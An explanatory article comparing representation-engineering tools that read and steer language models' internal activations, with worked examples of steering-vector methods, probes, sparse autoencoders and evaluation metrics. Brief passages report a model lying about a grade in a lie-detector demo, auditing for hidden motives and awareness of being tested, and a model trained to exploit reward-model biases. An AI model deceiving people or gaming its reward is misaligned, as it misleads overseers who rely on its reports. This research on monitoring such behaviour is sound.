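# Comparing tools that read and steer the internal representations of language models

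## What does it mean to read or steer a model's internal representations?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. To compute these probabilities, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, which researchers call its internal representations. Some tools read these numbers to detect whether a concept, such as French or dishonesty, is present in them. Others steer the model by changing the numbers while it runs, so that it writes something different. The field that builds both kinds of tool is called representation engineering.

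### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96. The usual description of what happens in the stack comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

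Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the step as

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the latest token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

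An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each GPT-3 activation has 12,288 entries, so a passage of a thousand tokens produces more than a billion numbers across the model's 96 layers.

Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the design is additive, information that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. An intervention in the middle of the stack can therefore reach the output. They also note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights (the fixed numbers a model learns in training) to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry of an activation, such as the 417th, to mean anything alone. Researchers instead look for directions, which are vectors that may point anywhere in the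 space and stand for a concept.

### Reading is a dot product, steering is an addition

In a toy model whose activations have three entries, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for "this text is in French". (Methods for finding v usually start from labelled examples.) To read an activation h, a tool computes the dot product h·v by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A token with activation (2, 1, 5) gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, and a second token with activation (−1, 0.5, 5) gives −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. With a threshold of 1, the tool reports French for the first token but not for the second.

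To steer, a tool replaces h with h + αv, where the number α is the steering strength. With α = 3, the first activation becomes (2, 1, 5) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 5), and the later layers use this new activation as their input. The French reading rises by exactly 3, to 5, because v has length 1. A negative strength lowers the reading. With α = −2, the original activation becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5), and the reading is 0.

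The same arithmetic shows how steering can go wrong. Steering didn't change the third entry, so it didn't affect anything the model represents there. But suppose formality lies along w = (1, 0, 0). Its reading rose from 2 to 3.8 when α was 3, which was unintended. Steering along v leaves readings unchanged only for directions at right angles to v. A space of 12,288 dimensions has room for at most 12,288 directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a model that can write about nearly anything presumably needs more concepts than that.

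### The linear representation hypothesis

Both operations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Most tools in the field rely on it too. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", but the name has only recently become popular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that many works assume the hypothesis to justify their methods without testing it. The survey also distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The known counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, count against only the strong version.

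What exactly the hypothesis asserts is less settled than its popularity suggests. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". An influential attempt to sort the family out is that of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, who found three ideas in circulation:

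- Pairs that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along the same line.
- A linear probe, meaning a linear classifier that takes activations as input, can measure the concept.
- Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves others alone, so that an English-to-French vector makes "roi" likelier relative to "king" without shifting the balance between "king" and "queen".

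Park and colleagues proved that a precise version of the first idea connects to the other two. But their proof concerns the last layer, just before the model scores the next token, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying it to the intermediate layers.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws the most useful distinction for comparing tools, between linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation, which justifies steering, means that an activation is a sum of vectors, one per feature, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. Linear accessibility, which justifies reading, means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength, up to a small error. The vector that represents a feature can differ from the vector that detects it.

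Even when concepts add linearly, the best vector for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation has two entries, "cat" adds (1, 0) to it, and "happy" adds (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product with cat's own vector, (1, 0), is 5 instead of 2, because happy also adds 3 to the first entry. The dot product with (1, −1) is 5 − 3 = 2, the correct strength, because (1, −1) is at right angles to happy's vector. But steering with (1, −1) would raise cat and lower happy at the same time.

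Garg and colleagues also show how the number of dimensions a model needs depends on how its features are read. Suppose a model has m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to store them. If the decoder has to be a dot product, the requirement grows roughly with the square of k. In both cases it grows only logarithmically with m, so a few thousand dimensions could in principle store a vast number of features, provided that few are active together.

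### Where the two halves came from

Researchers read models' internal representations before they steered them. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer of an image-recognition network, leaving the network itself unchanged. They compared the probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, passing the images through random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score shows that information is available at some point in a network, but not that the network uses it.

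Earlier researchers had used numerical optimisation to search for each steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to steer language models by simple addition, using only two prompts to compute the vector. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the second set from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of an unrelated prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

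Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined the two lines of work into one programme in *Representation Engineering* and called its two parts reading and control. Their reading score is the dot product above, and their simplest form of control is the addition. They kept the two parts together because reading alone shows only a correlation between a pattern of activations and a concept. If pushing the activations along the same direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, that is causal evidence that the direction matters. They also warned that a direction that works well for reading may still fail to control anything. Later surveys kept the two-part scheme, including *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025).

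### Uses, and the cheaper ways to get the same thing

The most obvious use of reading is monitoring a model while it works. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that tracks a dishonesty direction token by token. In one demonstration, the model played a student who had earned a D− and destroyed the teacher's gradebook, and when pressed, it claimed a B+. Auditing is slower, and involves a specialist examining a model for tendencies that its output may not reveal. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors who use a second language model to put activations into words, so they can look for hidden motivations or unspoken awareness that the model is being tested.

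Steering adjusts a model's behaviour without retraining. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), it can work from few examples, adds almost no computation when the model runs, and can be switched on or off for each request. The paper, a survey of more than 130 papers, also concludes that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. Other comparisons cast doubt on that conclusion, and the results depend heavily on how hard the experimenters tried with the alternatives.

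Prompting means putting the request in words, and it needs no access to the model's internals. It is an alternative to reading as well as to steering, since one can ask a model whether a statement is true. Zou and colleagues did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring, three Llama 2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average. Using a truthfulness direction raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. But asking the models in words to rate each answer's truthfulness reached 47%, so about half of the apparent gain did not require access to the internals. For the middle-sized model, the direction gave 50% to 54% and asking in words gave 50%.

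Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so each task requires storing a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), requires much less storage. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so an input x yields Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A square matrix of GPT-3's width has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have 98,304 at rank 4. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and quality matched or beat full fine-tuning. Merging BA into W after training also keeps the model as fast as before.

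LoRA is an alternative to steering that also needs little compute. It is more flexible in one respect, because the term it adds, BAx, depends on the input, whereas the basic steering tool adds the same vector whatever the text. Steering has the advantages that it may need no training run and that a user can adjust its strength with a single number.

### How researchers keep score

Researchers can check a reading tool's output against known labels. Suppose a deception detector scores ten answers, four of them deceptive. The deceptive answers get 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the honest ones get 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three answers, two of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are deceptive, here 2/3. Recall is the share of deceptive answers that the detector flags, here 2/4. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision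 × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.57.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one here. The deceptive answer scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

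| Same detector, different conditions | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.875 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Threshold 0.25, with 600 honest answers that score in the same proportions | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.875 |

The last row is closest to everyday use of a monitor, where deception is presumably rare. The AUROC is unchanged, but there are fifty false alarms for every real case.

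Steered text can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers usually have another language model grade it when there are thousands of paragraphs to check. They give this LLM judge the text and a description of what to look for, such as whether a paragraph is about weddings or whether it still makes sense, and use the grade it returns. Turner and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether each of 100 steered completions per topic was on that topic. The main evidence for this practice is a 2023 test of chat assistants in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cautions that this figure does not apply to every subject and grading scheme.

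Language models used as judges are also biased. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of them favoured whichever answer came first, and that all of them could be misled by answers padded with repetition, GPT-4 much less than the others. Judges also tend to favour a confident tone and text from their own model family. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's. Two teams that grade the same steered text with different judges could therefore rank the tools differently.

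## How is a concept direction computed from labelled examples?

Reading and steering both need a direction v. The usual way to find one is to collect texts that contain the concept (positives) and texts that don't (negatives), run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and reduce the two sets of activations to a single vector. The methods below differ mainly in that last step. None of them changes the model's weights or uses what the model writes, whereas a separate family of methods trains the vector on the model's output.

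Suppose activations have only two entries. The first is 2 if a text is polite and 0 if it isn't. The second depends on the topic, and is 3 for cooking and −3 for football. One text of each kind gives four activations:

| | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Polite (positive) | (2, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Not polite (negative) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) |

A good method should return (1, 0) or a multiple of it. The difficulty is that topic varies more than politeness.

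### Averages: DiffMean and CAA

DiffMean, short for difference in means, is the simplest method:

v = mean of positives − mean of negatives.

In this example, subtracting the class means gives v = (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0). Topic cancels out because each class contains as much cooking as football. The dot product with v is 4 for both polite texts and 0 for the other two, so the direction separates the classes perfectly.

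Labelled examples can be cheap to produce. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared most of the methods in this section on 500 concepts, using 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each. A language model wrote the positive examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the examples for one concept cost under a cent.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from matched pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built them from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy:

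1. Append the letter of the sycophantic answer to the question to make the positive, and the other letter to make the negative.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the letter.
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one, and average over all N pairs: v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of prompt pairs, rather than the single pair in Turner and colleagues' earlier method, so that the peculiarities of any one pair would average out. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

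The two texts in a pair differ by a single token, the answer letter, and the model represents that letter as well as the concept. Suppose the second entry of the activation is now 3 after "A" and −3 after "B". If the sycophantic answer is A in one question and B in the next, the differences are (2, 3) − (0, −3) = (2, 6) and (2, −3) − (0, 3) = (2, −6), which average to (2, 0). If the sycophantic answer is always A, the average is (2, 6), and the direction mostly represents the letter A. Wehner and colleagues therefore advise randomising the order of the answers.

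Averaging the differences between matched pairs gives the same result as subtracting one class's average from the other's, so CAA and DiffMean produce the same vector from the same activations. Matched pairs help because they make the two classes alike in other respects, not because the formula differs.

### Principal components: PCA and LAT

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It subtracts the mean from every point, then finds the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·h)² over the centred points h. This vector is the first principal component.

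Wu and colleagues apply PCA to the positives alone. In the example, subtracting their mean (2, 0) leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first principal component is (0, 1). The readings along it are 3 and −3 for both the polite texts and the others. This gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, because the component captures topic instead of politeness. Including the negatives gives the same component, because the centred points are then (±1, ±3), and their squares add up to 4 in the first entry and 36 in the second. Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two versions on their real data.

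PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction either, since u and −u capture the same variation. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average readings of the two classes and flips the direction if the positive class has the lower average. In the example both averages are 0, so this comparison can't determine the sign.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues introduced, tries to remove irrelevant variation by subtracting activations from each other before running PCA:

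1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept and ends with words such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Record the activation at the last token.
3. Group the texts into pairs, typically 5 to 128 of them.
4. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and scale the difference to length 1.
5. Run PCA on the differences, and use labels to choose the sign.

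Zou and colleagues form the pairs at random by default, so that the method needs no labels before the last step. Wu and colleagues also use random pairs. The four activations can form six pairs, with differences of (2, 0) twice, (0, 6) twice, (2, 6) and (2, −6). Because the order within a pair is also random, the differences average out to about zero over many pairs, and PCA's centring step has little effect. The squared differences add up to 16 in the first entry and 144 in the second, so PCA returns the topic direction, (0, 1). Scaling each difference to length 1 changes these sums to 2.2 and 3.8, but the result is still (0, 1).

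Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, apply LAT to matched pairs instead. If each polite text is paired with the impolite text on the same topic, both differences are (2, 0) and topic cancels out. But standard PCA subtracts the mean of the differences, which leaves only zeros. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses this case, in which every positive differs from its negative by the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly, while PCA returns the direction in which the differences vary most, which may be unrelated to it.

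For concepts such as honesty, where the model is run on the same text under two opposite instructions, Zou and colleagues multiply every second difference by −1 before PCA. This sign change can determine whether LAT finds the concept. In the example, the differences become (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their mean is zero and they vary only along the first entry, so PCA returns (1, 0).

### Classifiers: the linear probe and ITI

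A linear probe learns a weight vector w, and usually a constant b, that turn an activation into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over all examples. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so it is small when p is near 1 for positives and near 0 for negatives. The trained w is the concept direction.

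With w = (3, 0) and b = −3, the polite texts in the example get p = 0.95 and the others 0.05, for a loss of about 0.05. Doubling both to (6, 0) and −6 cuts the loss to about 0.002. Whenever a probe separates the classes perfectly, scaling up w and b keeps lowering the loss, so the length of w doesn't measure how far apart the classes are. The length of the DiffMean vector (2, 0) does measure this, and adding the vector to the impolite cooking text at (0, 3) gives (2, 3), the position of the polite cooking text.

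Cai and colleagues' probe includes b, but Wu and colleagues' does not. Without b, the probe in the example cannot give the impolite texts a probability below 0.5 on average, although it still ranks the polite ones higher.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses probes to decide where to steer. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own small output vector. LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. To make this model more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, proceeded as follows:

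1. They ran it on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false, and recorded every head's output at the last token.
2. They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%.
3. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads they computed a direction θ of length 1 and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it. While the model writes, ITI adds ασθ to the head's output, where α is the steering strength.

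In the last step, ITI uses the difference in means as the direction. Li and colleagues also tried the probe's own weights, which worked less well. If a head's outputs were the four activations in the example, its probe would classify all of them correctly and ITI would keep the head. θ would be (1, 0), and the readings 2, 2, 0 and 0 would have a standard deviation of 1. With α = 2, ITI would therefore add (2, 0). ITI would drop a head whose outputs were the same for both classes, because its probe would score 50%.

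ITI needs more computation than DiffMean because it trains a probe for every attention head, but Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples are enough to find the heads and directions.

Choosing heads by probe accuracy works only if the heads differ in accuracy. Cai and colleagues tried ITI on instructions such as "Answer in lowercase", using questions with the instruction as positive examples and the same questions without it as negatives. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. Depending on the instruction, the probes for 643 to 745 of them classified all 40 validation examples correctly, so the software's tie-breaking determined which 48 heads ITI selected. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up superficial cues that many heads can detect, such as the wording of the instruction.

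### One name for several procedures

Papers use the names of these methods inconsistently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists DiffMean and CAA as separate methods, although they share a formula. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses "CAA" to mean the activation on a single prompt per concept minus a baseline, which is closer to Turner and colleagues' method.

The methods based on PCA vary more. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, test one they call "RepE" and credit it to Zou and colleagues. It subtracts the mean of the negatives from each positive, and takes the direction along which the results are longest, without centring them again. Even on four activations these variants disagree:

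| Name and source | Input to the calculation | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, Wu and colleagues | Positives, minus their own mean | (0, 1), topic |
| PCA, Cai and colleagues | Positives and negatives together | (0, 1), topic |
| PCA, *EasySteer* (one of two versions) | Each activation minus the midpoint of its matched pair | (1, 0), politeness |
| LAT, Wu and colleagues | Scaled differences between random pairs | (0, 1), topic |
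| LAT, Zou and colleagues (honesty) | Differences between matched pairs, every second one multiplied by −1 | (1, 0), politeness |
| RepE, Xenos and colleagues | Positives, minus the mean of the negatives | (0, 1), topic |

Both versions that succeed here use matched pairs, and they can fail if the pairs are badly matched. If the polite cooking text is paired with the impolite football text, and the other two texts with each other, the *EasySteer* version returns topic. Zou and colleagues' version still finds politeness in these two pairs, because the sign change gives both differences a 6 in the topic entry, and centring removes it. Over many such pairs, with sign changes unrelated to topic, it would return topic too. A poor score for LAT with random pairs is therefore weak evidence about how LAT performs with matched pairs. DiffMean and CAA return (2, 0) under either pairing.

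The methods also differ in normalisation, which is easy to miss. Wu and colleagues scale all but one of their final directions to length 1, while CAA as Panickssery and colleagues define it keeps the raw length. A steering strength of 1 therefore moves an activation by 1 unit with a scaled direction, but by the full average difference between the classes with CAA. ITI measures its steering strength, α, in standard deviations, so α isn't comparable with either.

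### Which layer and which token?

Panickssery and colleagues computed a CAA vector at every layer and tested each by using it to steer the model on 50 held-out questions. The best layer was around the 13th of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 chat model, and usually the 14th or 15th of 40 in the larger one. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the letters A and B always formed separate clusters. In the smaller model, however, refusals and non-refusals separated visibly only from layer 10 onwards, so a vector from an earlier layer would have had little to do with refusal.

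Searching for the best layer takes extra labelled data and many runs, so comparisons often test only a few layers. Xenos and colleagues fixed one layer per model. Cai and colleagues tried three layers for several of their tasks. Wu and colleagues used two layers per model where pretrained sparse autoencoders were available. A method can lose such a comparison simply because its best layer wasn't tested.

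The choice of token matters because an activation reflects only the text up to that token. CAA uses the answer letter, and *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) uses the last token of each input in its general description of the method. LAT usually uses the last token of its template, where the activation can reflect both the text and the question about it. In their tool-use experiments, Cai and colleagues used the marker that ends the model's turn, which is the same token after every response. The last token of the response itself can vary, for example between a full stop and a bracket.

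Zou and colleagues tested how much the token position matters when a user's hint is misleading. They ran descriptions of scenarios through Llama-2-7B-Chat and used its internal representations to judge how happy each scenario was. With the hint, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness" in the template. On a set of science questions, however, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy at one of the concept's tokens than at the last token.

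Other methods use more than one token from each text. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) averages over the last several tokens of each answer, and also replaces ITI's linear probes with small neural networks. Xenos and colleagues first average over all the tokens in each text, so each text counts equally. Wu and colleagues pool the tokens of all texts, so long texts count more than short ones. They also train their probe with every token of a positive text labelled as an instance of the concept, including words like "the" and "of".

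Suppose the polite cooking text has 90 tokens, the polite football text has 10, and every token in a text has that text's activation. The pooled mean of the positives is then (2, 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = (2, 2.4). If the two negatives are equally long, DiffMean gives (2, 2.4), which points more toward cooking than toward politeness.

### What else gets into the direction

A skewed choice of texts causes the same problem. If nine in ten polite texts are about cooking and the impolite ones are evenly split between cooking and football, DiffMean is again (2, 2.4). Its dot product is 7.2 with an impolite cooking text and −3.2 with a polite football text, so a politeness detector that used it would rank the impolite text higher. Used as a steering vector, it would push the model towards cooking.

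Xenos and colleagues deliberately created such a skew. They took ten of Wu and colleagues' concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built one training set with natural proportions and another with about 90% of the examples from a single group. They computed each direction as the concept's mean minus the average of all the class means. With the skewed set, the direction's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 would mean that the two were parallel. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that topic caused the drop.

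That repair requires knowing which confound to remove. Xenos and colleagues' own method avoids this requirement by comparing the target concept with many others. It keeps only the part of the direction that lies in dimensions where the target's activations vary more than the other concepts' activations do on average. It scored 0.543 on the skewed set. However, it needs labelled examples of several concepts, while DiffMean needs only examples of one concept and a set of negatives.

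Topic, style, formatting and length can all enter the direction in this way if they differ systematically between the classes, and the procedures for generating examples make some of these differences likely. In Wu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while the much smaller model to be steered wrote the negatives. The positives for a programming concept all answer programming instructions, but only about 15% of the negatives do, because all concepts share one pool of negatives to save money. DiffMean therefore cannot separate the concept from code in general or from GPT-4o-mini's style. Cai and colleagues' pairs for mathematical reasoning have a similar weakness, since GPT-5.1 wrote the good solutions and the model under test wrote the others.

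Their 8,100 pairs for tool use are more carefully constructed. Both halves of a pair contain the same request and list of tools, and only the response differs. For the direction "call a tool", a third of the negatives ask for missing information, a third decline, and a third answer directly. If all the negatives had been refusals, the direction could have represented "don't refuse" instead.

A quick way to check a contrast set is to project its activations onto the direction and measure how far apart the classes are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) did this for 36 datasets with 500 positives and 500 negatives each, and found that wider separation predicted more reliable steering. But this check can't identify which difference between the classes the direction has captured. In the flawed multiple-choice set above, where the sycophantic answer was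 always A, the direction (2, 6) gives 22 for every positive and −18 for every negative, and most of that gap comes from the letter.

A stronger test is to change the suspected confound and see whether the effect changes with it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed CAA directions from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

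With the original letters, steering shifted the models' preference between the two answers by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, averaged over four models. Under the five other letter assignments, the shift towards the original letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13. The shift towards the original meaning was smaller every time, between −0.97 and 2.18, so much of the apparent control over social judgement was a shift towards a letter.

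This effect appeared mainly in the later layers that Gao and colleagues tested. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length carried 96.3% of the effect, so a confound can dominate the result while making up a small part of the vector. The directions also reflected the letter more than the meaning overall on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, they reflected the meaning more.

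## How do tools that need no concept labels work?

Tools that need labelled examples are limited to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. Several tools need no concept labels, so they can find concepts that nobody was looking for. Sparse autoencoders and single neurons supply candidate directions, and researchers then work out what each one represents. The Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and maximally-activating example metamodels translate an activation or a direction into words. With all of these tools, someone still has to show that the description matches the activation or direction.

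### Sparse autoencoders find features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it on activations from ordinary text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to extract interpretable features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature, has a detector e and a direction d. The encoder uses the detectors to compute how strongly each feature is present in an activation h:

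fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the directions, usually with a constant vector added:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the earlier example, "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1), so the activation (5, 3) contains cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3. An ideal SAE would recover these strengths with the detectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy, and its decoder would rebuild the activation as 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). We read a concept's strength with its detector, but we normally steer by adding the direction the decoder uses for it, such as (1, 0) for cat.

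Training adjusts all the detectors and directions to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is necessary because a dictionary usually has far more entries than an activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. If the dictionary also contained (0, 1), the SAE could rebuild (5, 3) as 5·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1). The penalty would be 8λ, compared with (2 + 3 × 1.41)λ, or about 6.2λ, using cat and happy.

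However, the penalty favors low total strength, whether or not the resulting features are meaningful. A single feature pointing along (5, 3) would incur a penalty of only 5.8λ, so training may produce a "happy cat" feature instead of separate ones if texts about happy cats are common enough. The penalty also makes strengths too low. With λ = 0.1, reducing cat from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

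Some SAEs avoid this second problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used an SAE of this kind with about 131,000 features for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. In this SAE, a feature counts as active only if its strength exceeds about 1.6.

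The reconstruction is never perfect, and someone who looks only at the features cannot see what it leaves out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate was informal and relied on extrapolated scaling curves. Bushnaq added that papers made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

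### A language model names them

Training produces features with numbers, not names. The usual way to name one has three steps:

1. Run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages in which the feature is strongest.
2. Mark the tokens that activate it, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, and test whether it can predict which new passages activate the feature.

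When De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this for 512 features, the judge used the descriptions to correctly identify 71% of the new passages that activated the feature.

Finding a feature and naming it are separate steps, and either can fail. An SAE may have no feature for a concept, in which case better naming cannot help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on generic text yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

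In other cases the feature exists but its name is misleading. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike, although only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to concern blue, judging by the words they promoted, but the passages that activated one of them were not specific to blue. Poor names, as well as poor directions, could therefore explain why Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs.

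### The Jacobian lens links directions to words

A simpler way to put an activation into words is to find which words it makes the model more likely to write. The oldest version, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the model's final matrix, skipping the layers in between. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026, accounts for those layers.

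A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here show how much each number at the end of the network changes when one entry of an earlier activation rises slightly. Suppose that, on average over many texts, raising the first entry by 1 raises the final score of "rabbit" by 0.5 and that of "mouse" by 1, while raising the second entry by 1 raises rabbit's score by 2 and lowers mouse's by 1. For the activation (1, 3), the lens gives rabbit 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 and mouse 1 − 3 = −2. It does the same for the whole vocabulary and returns the words with the highest scores.

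This gives each word its own direction at the earlier layer, such as (0.5, 2) for "rabbit", and reading it is again a dot product. One can also use the lens in reverse to get a steering vector from words alone. Makwana (2026) tried this in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, using a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for interpretability tools. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, they were brittle and made the model prone to hallucination.

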